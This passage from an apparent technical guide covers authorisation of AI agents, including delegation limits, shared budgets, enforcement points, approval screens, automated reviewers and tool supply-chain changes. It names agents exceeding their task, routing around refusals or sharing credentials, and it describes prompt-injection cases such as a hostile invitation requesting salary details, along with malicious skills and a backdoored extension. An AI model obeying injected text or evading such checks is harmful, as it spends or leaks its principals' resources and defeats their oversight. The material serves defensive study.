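Software can trim an excessive request, as in this example, or reject it. Rejection is often better for agents, because a request that includes an unapproved supplier may come from a planning error or a hostile message. An agent that doesn't notice the trimming may also negotiate with supplier D for an hour before the order fails.

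Someone also has to define what counts as a narrower permission. Software can work out that €4,000 is less than €10,000, but it needs a rule saying that bearings are parts. One company's system may use "order" to mean a binding purchase, while another's uses it to mean a reservation. Bucci and Lu argue that the terms of a delegation should travel with it, since a system that receives only some of them may allow more than the principal intended.

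Attenuation limits each grant but not the recipient's total powers. Bucci, Caballero and Karp point out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that a delegate may combine what it receives with permissions it already has. For example, the payment sub-agent can legitimately have bank access that its delegator lacks. Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy through the same kind of combination, so each tool call should specify which grant it relies on, and the decision point should ignore the others.

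### Rules on passing authority on

Each hop adds risk, but Bucci and colleagues consider a complete ban on redelegation a failure in its own right. If the purchasing agent needs help with an order but can't issue a smaller grant, it can easily work around the ban by sharing its own credential with the helper. The helper can then spend the full €10,000 with any of the three suppliers, the log attributes its orders to the purchasing agent, and nobody can withdraw its access without also withdrawing the purchasing agent's.

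This argument is strongest where an agent needs help and can copy its credential. A token bound to a private key that the agent can't export makes copying harder, but the purchasing agent could still forward the helper's requests under its own name. A ban on delegation is reasonable for the worker at the end of the chain, which places one order and has no reason to delegate. For the other agents, Bucci and colleagues' alternative of enforcing attenuation at every link is more realistic.

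An agent that is competent to do something may still be a poor judge of who else should do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, therefore suggests "meta-permissions", which control the permissions an agent may grant to others. In the notation above, each agent has a grantable set *G*ᵢ, a subset of *A*ᵢ, and the next agent receives *G*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ₊₁. For example, the purchasing agent might be allowed to order from all three suppliers but to delegate only orders from supplier A.

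If the agent can't judge whether a delegate is trustworthy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it consult an outside verifier, which checks the proposal and approves the transfer of permissions. For the purchasing agent, the verifier could be a program that checks the sub-agent against the company's register, with a person handling exceptions. Another language model reading the same message from the supplier would be a weaker choice, because hostile text in the message might mislead both.

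Tomašev and colleagues also vary permissions with the stakes. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, while high-stakes access would last only for the immediate task and might need a person's approval. They would let standing permissions depend on an agent's reputation score. Reputation is a less convincing basis for permission to spend. As they acknowledge, an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, and a record of small orders is weak evidence of how it will handle a large one.

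In a long chain, the first principal can't realistically check every agent at the far end. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The responsibility has to fall on a person or company behind the agent because, as Bucci and colleagues note, nobody can sanction the agent itself. In the purchasing example, a natural firebreak is the boundary with the supplier's agent. Either the supplier would accept responsibility for any agents it uses, or the buyer's sub-agent would stop and ask the manager.

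### A compositional framework for delegation

The framework that Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, published in June 2026 turns several of these rules into software. They distinguish six types of delegation, which an operator can combine:

- Full delegation lets the agent do everything the delegator can.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only while a condition holds, such as a connection from the company network.
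- Depth-bounded delegation allows at most *K* further hops, so *K* = 0 forbids redelegation.
- Temporal delegation has a start or end time.
- Group delegation requires several principals to agree, for example two of three managers.

The framework adds agents to a company's existing relationship-based rules and leaves the rules for people unchanged. An agent can use a resource only if it meets all three of the following conditions. A person with access to the resource must have delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents. The agent must have an active session in a suitable part of the organisation, and the resource must fall within the scope of the delegation.

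In the main example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one sub-agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a hostile instruction to publish the project's code. The reading agent may treat the instruction as legitimate, but it has no permission to access the code. The attack would also have to reach the coding agent, and the harm would then depend on what that agent is permitted to do.

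Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent receives a permission under the framework only if a person has that permission, a valid chain of delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope. If a delegation expires, everything that depended on it stops working. The proof assumes a well-formed policy, and in practice the protection also requires every tool call to pass through an enforcement point.

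The theorem is weaker than the attenuation rule in two ways. First, it limits each agent to what the person at the start of the chain may do, but it doesn't show that a sub-agent has no more authority than the agent that delegated to it. The scope condition covers only the acting agent's own session, and Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to whoever writes the policy. Second, the theorem requires only that at least one person the agent represents is authorised. If Alice and Bob share an agent, Bob's access might justify an action that the agent takes for Alice. Giving each person a separate agent identity would avoid this.

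Speed doesn't appear to be an obstacle. Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 relationships, and ran it on a laptop-class processor. The median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. In the larger cases, mean times were about twice as long as without agents, so some checks were much slower than the median. The benchmark measured speed and memory use, not whether the rules stop attacks.

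### Aggregation bounds

Neither the formal rule nor the framework can enforce the manager's €10,000 budget. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three supplier sub-agents and gives each a limit of €4,000. Each grant passes the attenuation test because €4,000 is less than €10,000, but together the sub-agents can spend €12,000. Ten sub-agents could spend €40,000, so the budget does not effectively limit an agent that can start sub-agents freely.

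The intersection misses this because it compares a grant only with its parent, not with the other grants. Ibrahim and Li say that their framework doesn't provide a general way to count. Surapani and colleagues name aggregation bounds as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Bucci and colleagues describe the same failure, in which an agent combines several grants to exceed what any one of them was meant to allow.

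Two solutions work for money. The simpler one is to divide the budget when the agent delegates. Each agent's own spending plus the limits it has given to others must stay within its own limit, so the three sub-agents might get €4,000, €4,000 and €2,000. This works even if the sub-agents can't contact a common system. But the others can't use money that one sub-agent doesn't need, so the third would have to refuse a €3,000 order even if the other two had spent nothing.

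The alternative is a shared ledger. Each sub-agent keeps its €4,000 limit, and every order also draws on the common €10,000. This uses the budget better but introduces a race. Suppose the agents have already spent €7,000, and two of them each want to place a €2,000 order:

| Step | First agent | Second agent | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that €3,000 remains | | €7,000 |
| 2 | | Reads that €3,000 remains | €7,000 |
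| 3 | Orders for €2,000 | | €9,000 |
| 4 | | Orders for €2,000 | €11,000 |

Both agents checked the balance, and both checks were correct when they made them. Checking faster only makes the collision less likely. The fix is to combine the check and the deduction in one atomic operation, meaning one that the database completes before it lets another request change the same balance:

```
UPDATE budget
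SET reserved = reserved + 2000
WHERE month = '2027-03'
  AND spent + reserved + 2000 <= 10000
```

The first request reserves €2,000, which leaves €1,000. The second request doesn't change the balance, and the enforcement point refuses its order. When the first order succeeds, the software moves its actual price from "reserved" to "spent". If an order fails, the software releases the reservation.

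If the connection drops after the agent sends the order, the supplier may or may not have accepted it, so the software should keep the money reserved until someone confirms the result. Releasing it too early would allow another agent to spend the same money. A retry should use the same order number so that it doesn't reserve the money or buy the parts twice. The ledger also has to cover every way to buy, because an agent could otherwise bypass it by ordering through a supplier's website.

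Information is harder to limit because nobody can add it up in euros. Separate permissions to read stock levels, past prices and the production calendar may each be harmless. Together, they let an agent work out how urgently the company needs a part and how much it would pay, which a supplier would like to know. Surapani and colleagues compare this to older attacks on statistical databases, where a series of permitted queries revealed a protected record. They warn that the old defences, such as adding noise to the answers, don't transfer directly to agents that use many tools. Possible defences include limits on queries, labels that follow sensitive data, and human approval for some outputs, but none is a settled solution.

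### Expiry dates

A grant of authority should end when the reason for it ends. Bucci and colleagues call it "ghost execution" when a valid credential continues to authorise actions after its purpose has ended. For example, if the company sells the machine that needed the bearings, the purchasing agent's token may still be valid for another three weeks, and it will pass every check during that time.

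A fixed expiry date limits the damage but doesn't solve the underlying problem. It also helps when a withdrawal of authority takes time to reach every enforcement point. But a very short lifetime may interrupt a legitimate task, and the agent then has to renew its authority, perhaps without a record of why it was granted. Frequent renewal requests can also lead people to approve broad permissions just to stop the interruptions.

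Surapani and colleagues suggest considering the life of the task and the number of uses as well as the life of the token, because a call that is proper as the first step of a job may be improper as the fiftieth. The worker that places a single order could have a token that lasts ten minutes and works once. The purchasing agent's grant could last until 31 March or until the manager closes the repair job, whichever comes first. The second condition works only if the system where the manager closes the job notifies the decision point.

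## Checking each tool call and asking for human approval

A grant limits an agent only if software checks every tool call against it before the call takes effect. One reason to put this check in ordinary software outside the model is that agents are poor at stopping themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

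### One order for €2,400

On 12 March, the supplier sub-agent proposes to order 40 bearings from supplier A for €2,400. The enforcement point holds the tool call and asks the decision point for an answer. The decision point needs these facts:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Supplier sub-agent | Its token and proof of possession |
| Proposed call | 40 bearings from supplier A for €2,400 | The tool call |
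| Delegation chain | Manager, purchasing agent, supplier sub-agent | The company's record of grants |
| Sub-agent's grant | Parts from A; €4,000; until 20 March | The same record |
| Month's budget | €7,000 of €10,000 spent or reserved | The shared ledger |
| Cancellation terms | Fixed fee | The supplier register |

The list does not include the agent's reasons for wanting the bearings. Surapani and colleagues warn against basing a decision on information from the model it is meant to control. The amount does come from the agent, so the ordering tool should state €2,400 as the maximum price in the order it sends to the supplier. Otherwise the supplier could accept the order and invoice for more.

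The policy fits in a few lines:

```
decide(order):
  if any grant in the chain is expired or revoked:
      refuse "no current authority"
  if the item is not a spare part:
      refuse "item not covered"
  if the supplier is not in the sub-agent's grant:
      refuse "supplier not allowed"
  if the supplier has no cancellation terms
     and nobody has approved this exact order:
      ask the purchasing manager
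  if not reserve(amount, sub-agent budget, monthly budget):
      refuse "over budget"
  allow this exact order, once
```

The `reserve` step checks both budgets and deducts from them in one atomic operation. It comes last so that an order waiting for a person's approval doesn't tie up money. When the person answers, the software runs the whole policy again, because the budget or the grant may have changed.

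Here the order brings the month's total to €9,400, so the decision point allows it. The enforcement point adds the company's credential and sends the order.

If the company had already committed €8,100, the total would reach €10,500 and the decision point would refuse the order before it left the company. The agent should receive the reason so that it can order fewer bearings, wait until April or ask the manager for more money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another path after a refusal. Splitting the order in two wouldn't work here, because both halves would draw on the same budget. The software should still stop an agent that keeps trying. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude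 Code* (2026).

A decision point can also return answers other than yes and no. Tallam lists six: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until a condition holds, and roll back an effect. Modifying a call needs care. For example, if software cut the order to the 31 bearings that the remaining €1,900 would buy but didn't tell the agent, the repair might run short of parts.

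### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point. Three of them cover the main choice:

| Place | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The task, earlier steps and the texts the agent has read | A call that takes another route avoids it |
| A gateway between agents and tools | The tool, the arguments and the grant, if the token carries it | It may not know the task or what prompted the call |
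| The tool itself | The exact operation and the current state of the data | It often sees only who holds the credential |

A check near the model has more context but is easier to bypass than one near the resource. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service can detect that the token is valid and the recipient is outside, but without more information it has to block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the agent's software can detect that the request came from an invitation. But if a sub-agent calls the email service directly, only a check at the service can block the call.

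For the purchasing agent, the gateway is the best place for the main check, provided that only the gateway holds the ordering credential, because the agent then can't place an order by another route. The agent's software can send the gateway a list of the texts the agent has read. A spending limit on the company's account with the supplier would block some of the orders that the gateway wrongly allows.

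Checks are fast enough here too. Tallam's policy engine made decisions in less than 10 microseconds, excluding the time to reach it over a network.

### Authority at the moment of use

Many systems check authority when a session begins and then rely on the result. Bucci and colleagues argue that this is the wrong time to check, because a grant can remain valid after its purpose has ended. They compare the problem to a known type of software flaw, in which a program checks a condition but acts only after the condition has changed. The problem was less serious when people did the work, because a person who loses authority in the middle of a task usually stops, while an agent continues until something stops it.

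Bucci and colleagues also ask whether the person who gave a grant can still withdraw it. Suppose the purchasing manager falls seriously ill on 10 March. The agent's grant runs until 31 March and its token passes every check, but the person who would notice a bad order and revoke the grant is away. The checks don't record whether the manager is able to act. Bucci and colleagues call this "subject agency state" and propose five values: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the person becomes unresponsive, authority passes to someone they chose in advance.

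The question is good, but the proposed answer is hard to apply. Software would have to monitor people closely to infer their condition from their presence, responsiveness and behaviour patterns. The draft also leaves open who would have the authority to decide that someone is impaired. A company can rely on simpler facts, such as whether the manager's staff account is active and who the named deputy is. If the account closes, the decision point should refuse new orders until someone else takes over the grant.

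### How long a revoked token keeps working

Suppose the purchasing agent holds a token that lasts 60 minutes and places one €100 order a minute. The manager revokes the grant at minute 5, but the enforcement point checks only the token's signature and expiry time. The agent can continue for 55 minutes:

(60 − 5) minutes × 1 order a minute × €100 = €5,500

Shorter tokens reduce this loss, and checking the grant on every call nearly removes it:

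| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, revoked at minute 5 | 55 minutes | €5,500 |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | €500 |
| Check of the grant on every call | The time one order takes | About €100 |

Short-lived tokens help only if the authorisation server checks the grant before each renewal. Bucci and colleagues point out that refreshing a token at 3 a.m. does not renew the authority for a job someone set up at 9 a.m. the previous day. Short-lived tokens are still useful for tools that can't contact the company's decision point, such as a supplier's system.

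A check on every call can't remove the delay, because a revocation and an order can arrive at the same moment. The ledger can shorten it by checking that the grant is active and reserving the money in one atomic operation. The reservation then fails if the revocation reaches the database first, but if the order gets there first, it goes out and the company has to cancel it.

At one order a minute, 5-minute tokens need 12 renewals an hour, and checking every call needs 60 lookups an hour. Neither is a heavy load. The main drawback of checking every call is that purchasing depends on the decision point being available.

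### Failing closed and failing open

If the decision point doesn't respond, the enforcement point can refuse the call (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). Bucci and colleagues say that most systems continue when they can't complete a check, and that they should refuse by default.

An enforcement step that depends on a language model's safety verdict can fail when the verdict is unclear. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested such a step, which reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% with GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. With Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the verdicts were often too ambiguous to stop the run. Treating anything other than a clear approval as a refusal would probably have blocked more attacks, but it would also have stopped some harmless work.

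Bucci and colleagues accept failing open for emergency access, for safety-critical systems and where refusing would be worse than continuing. They want the designer to justify each exception in advance. For the purchasing agent, stock lookups could continue for an hour under the last known rules, because they change nothing. Orders should stop, since a person can still telephone the supplier in an emergency. But stopping an agent that controls the cooling of a chemical plant could be more dangerous than letting it continue.

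### Prompt injection as a way round authorisation

An agent that obeys a hostile email still presents a genuine token, so Surapani and colleagues argue that the possible damage depends on the agent's authority at that moment, not on how sophisticated the hostile text is.

Some defences mark outside content as untrusted, scan it for instructions or train the model to ignore them. These lower the chance that an agent obeys, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that obeys 2% of hostile messages therefore has about a 64% chance of obeying at least one of 50. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) did a similar calculation from tests on a small open model and found that a warning in the prompt reduced the attacker's chance of success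 over ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. That model is far weaker than current ones, so the formula is more useful here than the figures.

Other defences limit what untrusted text can trigger. Surapani and colleagues recommend three rules for the enforcement layer:

- Software labels every text the agent reads with its source.
- An agent that has read untrusted text needs new authorisation before it changes anything.
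- Arguments that come from untrusted text face stricter rules than arguments from the user.

In the purchasing example, the second rule would be a burden because a person would have to authorise almost every order, since the agent usually reads a supplier's quote first. A research system called CaMeL suggests a better approach. It plans the steps from the user's request, and a separate interpreter runs them, so outside text can supply values but can't add a step. A supplier's message could then fill in the price of the bearings, but it couldn't start a second payment or change the delivery address. The supplier could still quote too much, so the policy should also compare the price with past orders.

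### What enforcement achieves and costs

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. They measure attack success (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) and usefulness (the share of harmless tasks the agent completes).

Progent applies fixed rules to the tool and arguments of each call. It also uses a logic solver to check changes to the rules, so an update can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives Progent's revised results. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on each tool call and compares these checks with a tool filter, in which a model chooses the tools for a task before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results of AgentDojo's built-in defences from published logs. *CT0*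 (2026) tests a guard model that screens for attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| *NOMOS* | Falls to 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Tool filter, in the tests of *NOMOS* | Falls to 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% |
| Tool filter, from the published logs | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Injection classifier, from the published logs | 45.7% → 7.9% | 67.1% → 42.1% |
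| Repeating the user's request, from the published logs | 45.7% → 25.4% | 67.1% → 82.9% |
| Guard model in *CT0* | 25.0% → 6.3% | 71.9% → 40.6% |

The tests differ in tasks and setup, so small differences between rows mean little. The tool filter barely reduced usefulness in one test but reduced it a lot in the other. Even so, rules on individual calls performed best. They cut attack success to 1% or less and lowered usefulness by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 25 for the injection classifier and 31 for the guard model. Under attack, Progent raised the share of user tasks completed from 54.0% to 61.3%. Progent's results and the published logs come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the starting rates are probably out of date.

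A gate also can't stop a harmful tool call that its policy allows. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attacker controlled the model completely, so the test did not depend on the model's judgement. Four of the failures it analysed (22%) happened because the policy's author had not listed a dangerous pair of tools. In the purchasing example, rules about suppliers and budgets would not stop an order for 40 bearings that nobody needs.

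### Which calls should reach a person

Surapani and colleagues would require a person's approval for outside messages, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and software deployments. This is too broad for the purchasing agent because every request for a quote is an outside message and would need approval. The strictest reversibility class had the same problem. Human approval is most useful when the harm is serious and a fixed rule can't settle the question, such as whether to add a supplier.

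Approval can also cover a plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests that people use an approval step more actively when it concerns the direction of the work, though the gap doesn't measure attention directly because judging a plan is different from judging a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin prompts for approval of its plan and again when the finished code is ready for review. The purchasing manager could approve a week's list of parts, suppliers and maximum prices, and the gateway would then block any order that didn't match the list.

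### What the approver has to see

An approval prompt that shows only the next action can hide the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both on the approved list.

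They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

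For example, the last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked this statement to the events behind it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the new design did 7.9 points better than the screen before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

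The screen also depends on software that traces where the data came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When it could block calls by itself, the share of one agent's runs with unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, a larger improvement than any of the screens achieved with people.

The agent requesting approval must not write the text that the approver sees. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that a gateway outside the agent's control write this text from the actual tool call, and then execute only that call, once. The idea comes from European payment rules, which tie a payer's confirmation code to the amount and the payee. If the purchasing manager approves €2,400 to supplier A, the approval shouldn't cover €2,450 or a different delivery address.

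Many products fall short of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. Of the eight they could test for this flaw, four allowed an action to change between approval and execution. They also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read text from the gateway. They refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results show the value of accurate text but not how carefully a tired manager would read it.

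Approvals can also last too long. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users of its coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A session-long approval is a new grant, so it should specify an amount, a recipient list and an expiry time like any other. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that approval prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action. An operator with a reversibility inventory already has this information.

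### Why people end up approving everything

In approval fatigue, people grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. Bucci and colleagues see this as a reasonable response to software that asks about every action, regardless of its consequences.

Most commands are probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that wouldn't explain the decline.

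*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code could explain part of this shift.

Many people go further and switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking and 31 in which the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

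Standing rules could spare people repeated questions by letting them decide once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another used a model that referred some actions to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

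The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but it blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent was running. When the agent asked about actions beyond its task, they approved two thirds of them. A company should therefore give the job of writing firm limits to someone with time to think, rather than expect a busy manager to write them on a settings page.

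Learning rules from past approvals is even riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or under deadline pressure, so software that treats repeated approval as a preference could permanently allow actions they approved carelessly.

### Automated approval

Makers of coding agents have started to replace many of these prompts with a second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which works with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can act freely. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model examined the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without the reviewing model,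 it would have had to ask about all 720.

Most of this came from the sandbox, which made approval unnecessary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Automated reviewers perform well on clearly dangerous actions, according to tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on their own products. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions in which the agent's overeagerness caused harm.

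Actions are harder to review when permission is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Anthropic's reviewer on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The reviewer missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate in real use. Part of the gap arose because the agent could make risky changes through file edits, which the reviewer didn't examine. A reviewer that checks only some of the ways an agent can act has the same weakness as an enforcement point that the agent can avoid.

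Results on prompt injection also need a comparison with the model alone. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automated review reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. This is better evidence that a reviewer can help, but the remaining rate is still far too high for an agent that spends money.

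Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer can't give firm guarantees and shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The purchasing agent's supplier list and budget should therefore remain fixed rules. A reviewing model could check the orders those rules allow, for example by checking whether the company owns a machine that takes the part. It should rely on the company's records, not the supplier's messages.

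## Changing tools, agents and rules after they were approved

When the company approved the purchasing agent, its staff reviewed particular versions of the tools, the model and the rules. Any of these can change later while the permission stays in force:

| What changes | In the example | How the company can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's code | A new release of the payment tool stores card numbers | Compare the package with the approved copy |
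| A tool's definition | The ordering tool accepts a new delivery address | Compare every new tool list with the approved one |
| A remote service | The stock service answers the same request differently | Repeat test calls with known answers |
| The model | The provider puts a newer model behind the same name | Request a dated model version, and rerun tests before changing it |
| The agent's memory | A stored note gives new bank details for supplier A | Keep the source and date of every note |
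| The policy | A colleague raises the monthly limit | Keep a reviewed history of the rules |

Such changes are routine. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive entries for 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, a description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same, usually because the publisher had reworded the description. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes that most of these were ordinary migrations, but an agent's software cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover.

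The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan could not count changes to the tools themselves. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. For three of them, the difference appeared after a reinstall of the same version.

An agent's memory changes without a new release. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it. It also warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence. Nobody can review every note the purchasing agent writes, so it is more practical to give the notes no authority. The agent may remember that supplier A has new bank details, but the payment tool should take the details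 from the supplier register.

### Attacks through trusted tools

Some attackers wait until people trust a tool before altering it. Early releases of postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, were clean, but in September 2025 a new release began copying every message to an outside address.

A larger case in 2026 involved skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Attackers copied genuine skills on the public registry skills.sh, left the copies harmless while installs built up, and then added instructions to search for passwords and keys. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports over 1.7 million installs for one family of skills, though this counts downloads, not victims.

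Zenity (2026), the security company that found the campaign, reports that one malicious skill was installed more than 250,000 times and went undetected for months. Reading a skill may not reveal the problem because some skills fetch harmful instructions only when they run. Zenity therefore runs each skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and records what it does. Zenity has a product to promote, but *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also treats content that skills load at run time as a separate risk.

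Attackers can also take over a trusted name. On 29 October 2026, attackers put altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. These versions tried to install a permanent backdoor for remote access. They were available for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor's *Security notice* says that Anthropic did not develop the altered versions and that the incident affected at most 5,000 users.

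CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) traces the attack to an access key held by one of Cursor's suppliers. The key opened an archive of old coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. The attackers used those credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems, and used a stolen marketplace credential to distribute the extension.

A gateway that checks tool calls would not have stopped this attack. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so it can reach their files directly. A gateway would also miss the fake MCP servers described in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), which launched malware before the agent's first tool call. Extensions and MCP servers therefore need review before installation.

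### Updating the payment tool

Suppose the payment tool's publisher releases version 1.5, which adds one optional parameter:

```
1.4  pay_invoice(invoice_id, amount, payee_id)
1.5  pay_invoice(invoice_id, amount, payee_id,
                 save_card_details)
```

If `save_card_details` is true, the payment provider keeps the company's card number for later use. The company keeps running version 1.4 while it works through these steps:

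1. Identify the publisher. Staff check that version 1.5 comes from the same account or signing key as version 1.4.
2. Pin the release. Staff download version 1.5 once and record its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The installer rejects any file with a different hash.
3. Compare the versions. Software lists the differences in code, dependencies, tool definitions and network addresses.
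4. Decide which differences need fresh consent. The new parameter does, so the question goes to the finance manager, who is responsible for payments.
5. Release to a few agents. One payment sub-agent uses version 1.5 for small invoices, and the others stay on version 1.4.
6. Watch for errors, connections to new addresses and saved cards in the provider's account.
7. Widen the release, or return to version 1.4.

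Checking the publisher offers limited protection. According to Model Context Protocol, the official registry verifies that a publisher controls a GitHub account or web domain but leaves code scanning to others. Verification can also fail. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a flaw in how npm, the main JavaScript package registry, recognised authorised publishers.

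A signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a file. Software can use it to recognise later releases from the same publisher, but anyone who steals the key can also sign files. A hash check accepts only the exact file that the company reviewed, whoever published it. Docker (2025) similarly ties each MCP server it builds to one exact version of the source code.

The hash should cover the tool's dependencies as well as its own code. The company can't hash the code of a server that runs on someone else's computer, but it can still pin the server's address and tool definitions. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again if the address moves to another host.

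To detect hidden changes in a tool's behaviour, Chen and colleagues save its responses to a set of test calls and later compare new responses with them. In one of their tests, two of ten altered tools always passed because none of the saved calls triggered the altered behaviour. A tool that gives the right answer while secretly sending data elsewhere would also pass. Test calls to the payment tool need a test account, since a real call would spend money.

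Version 1.5 also needs checking after approval. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the entries that have changed before misses too much. It recommends tying each review to the exact content reviewed and rechecking everything at regular intervals.

### Which differences need fresh consent

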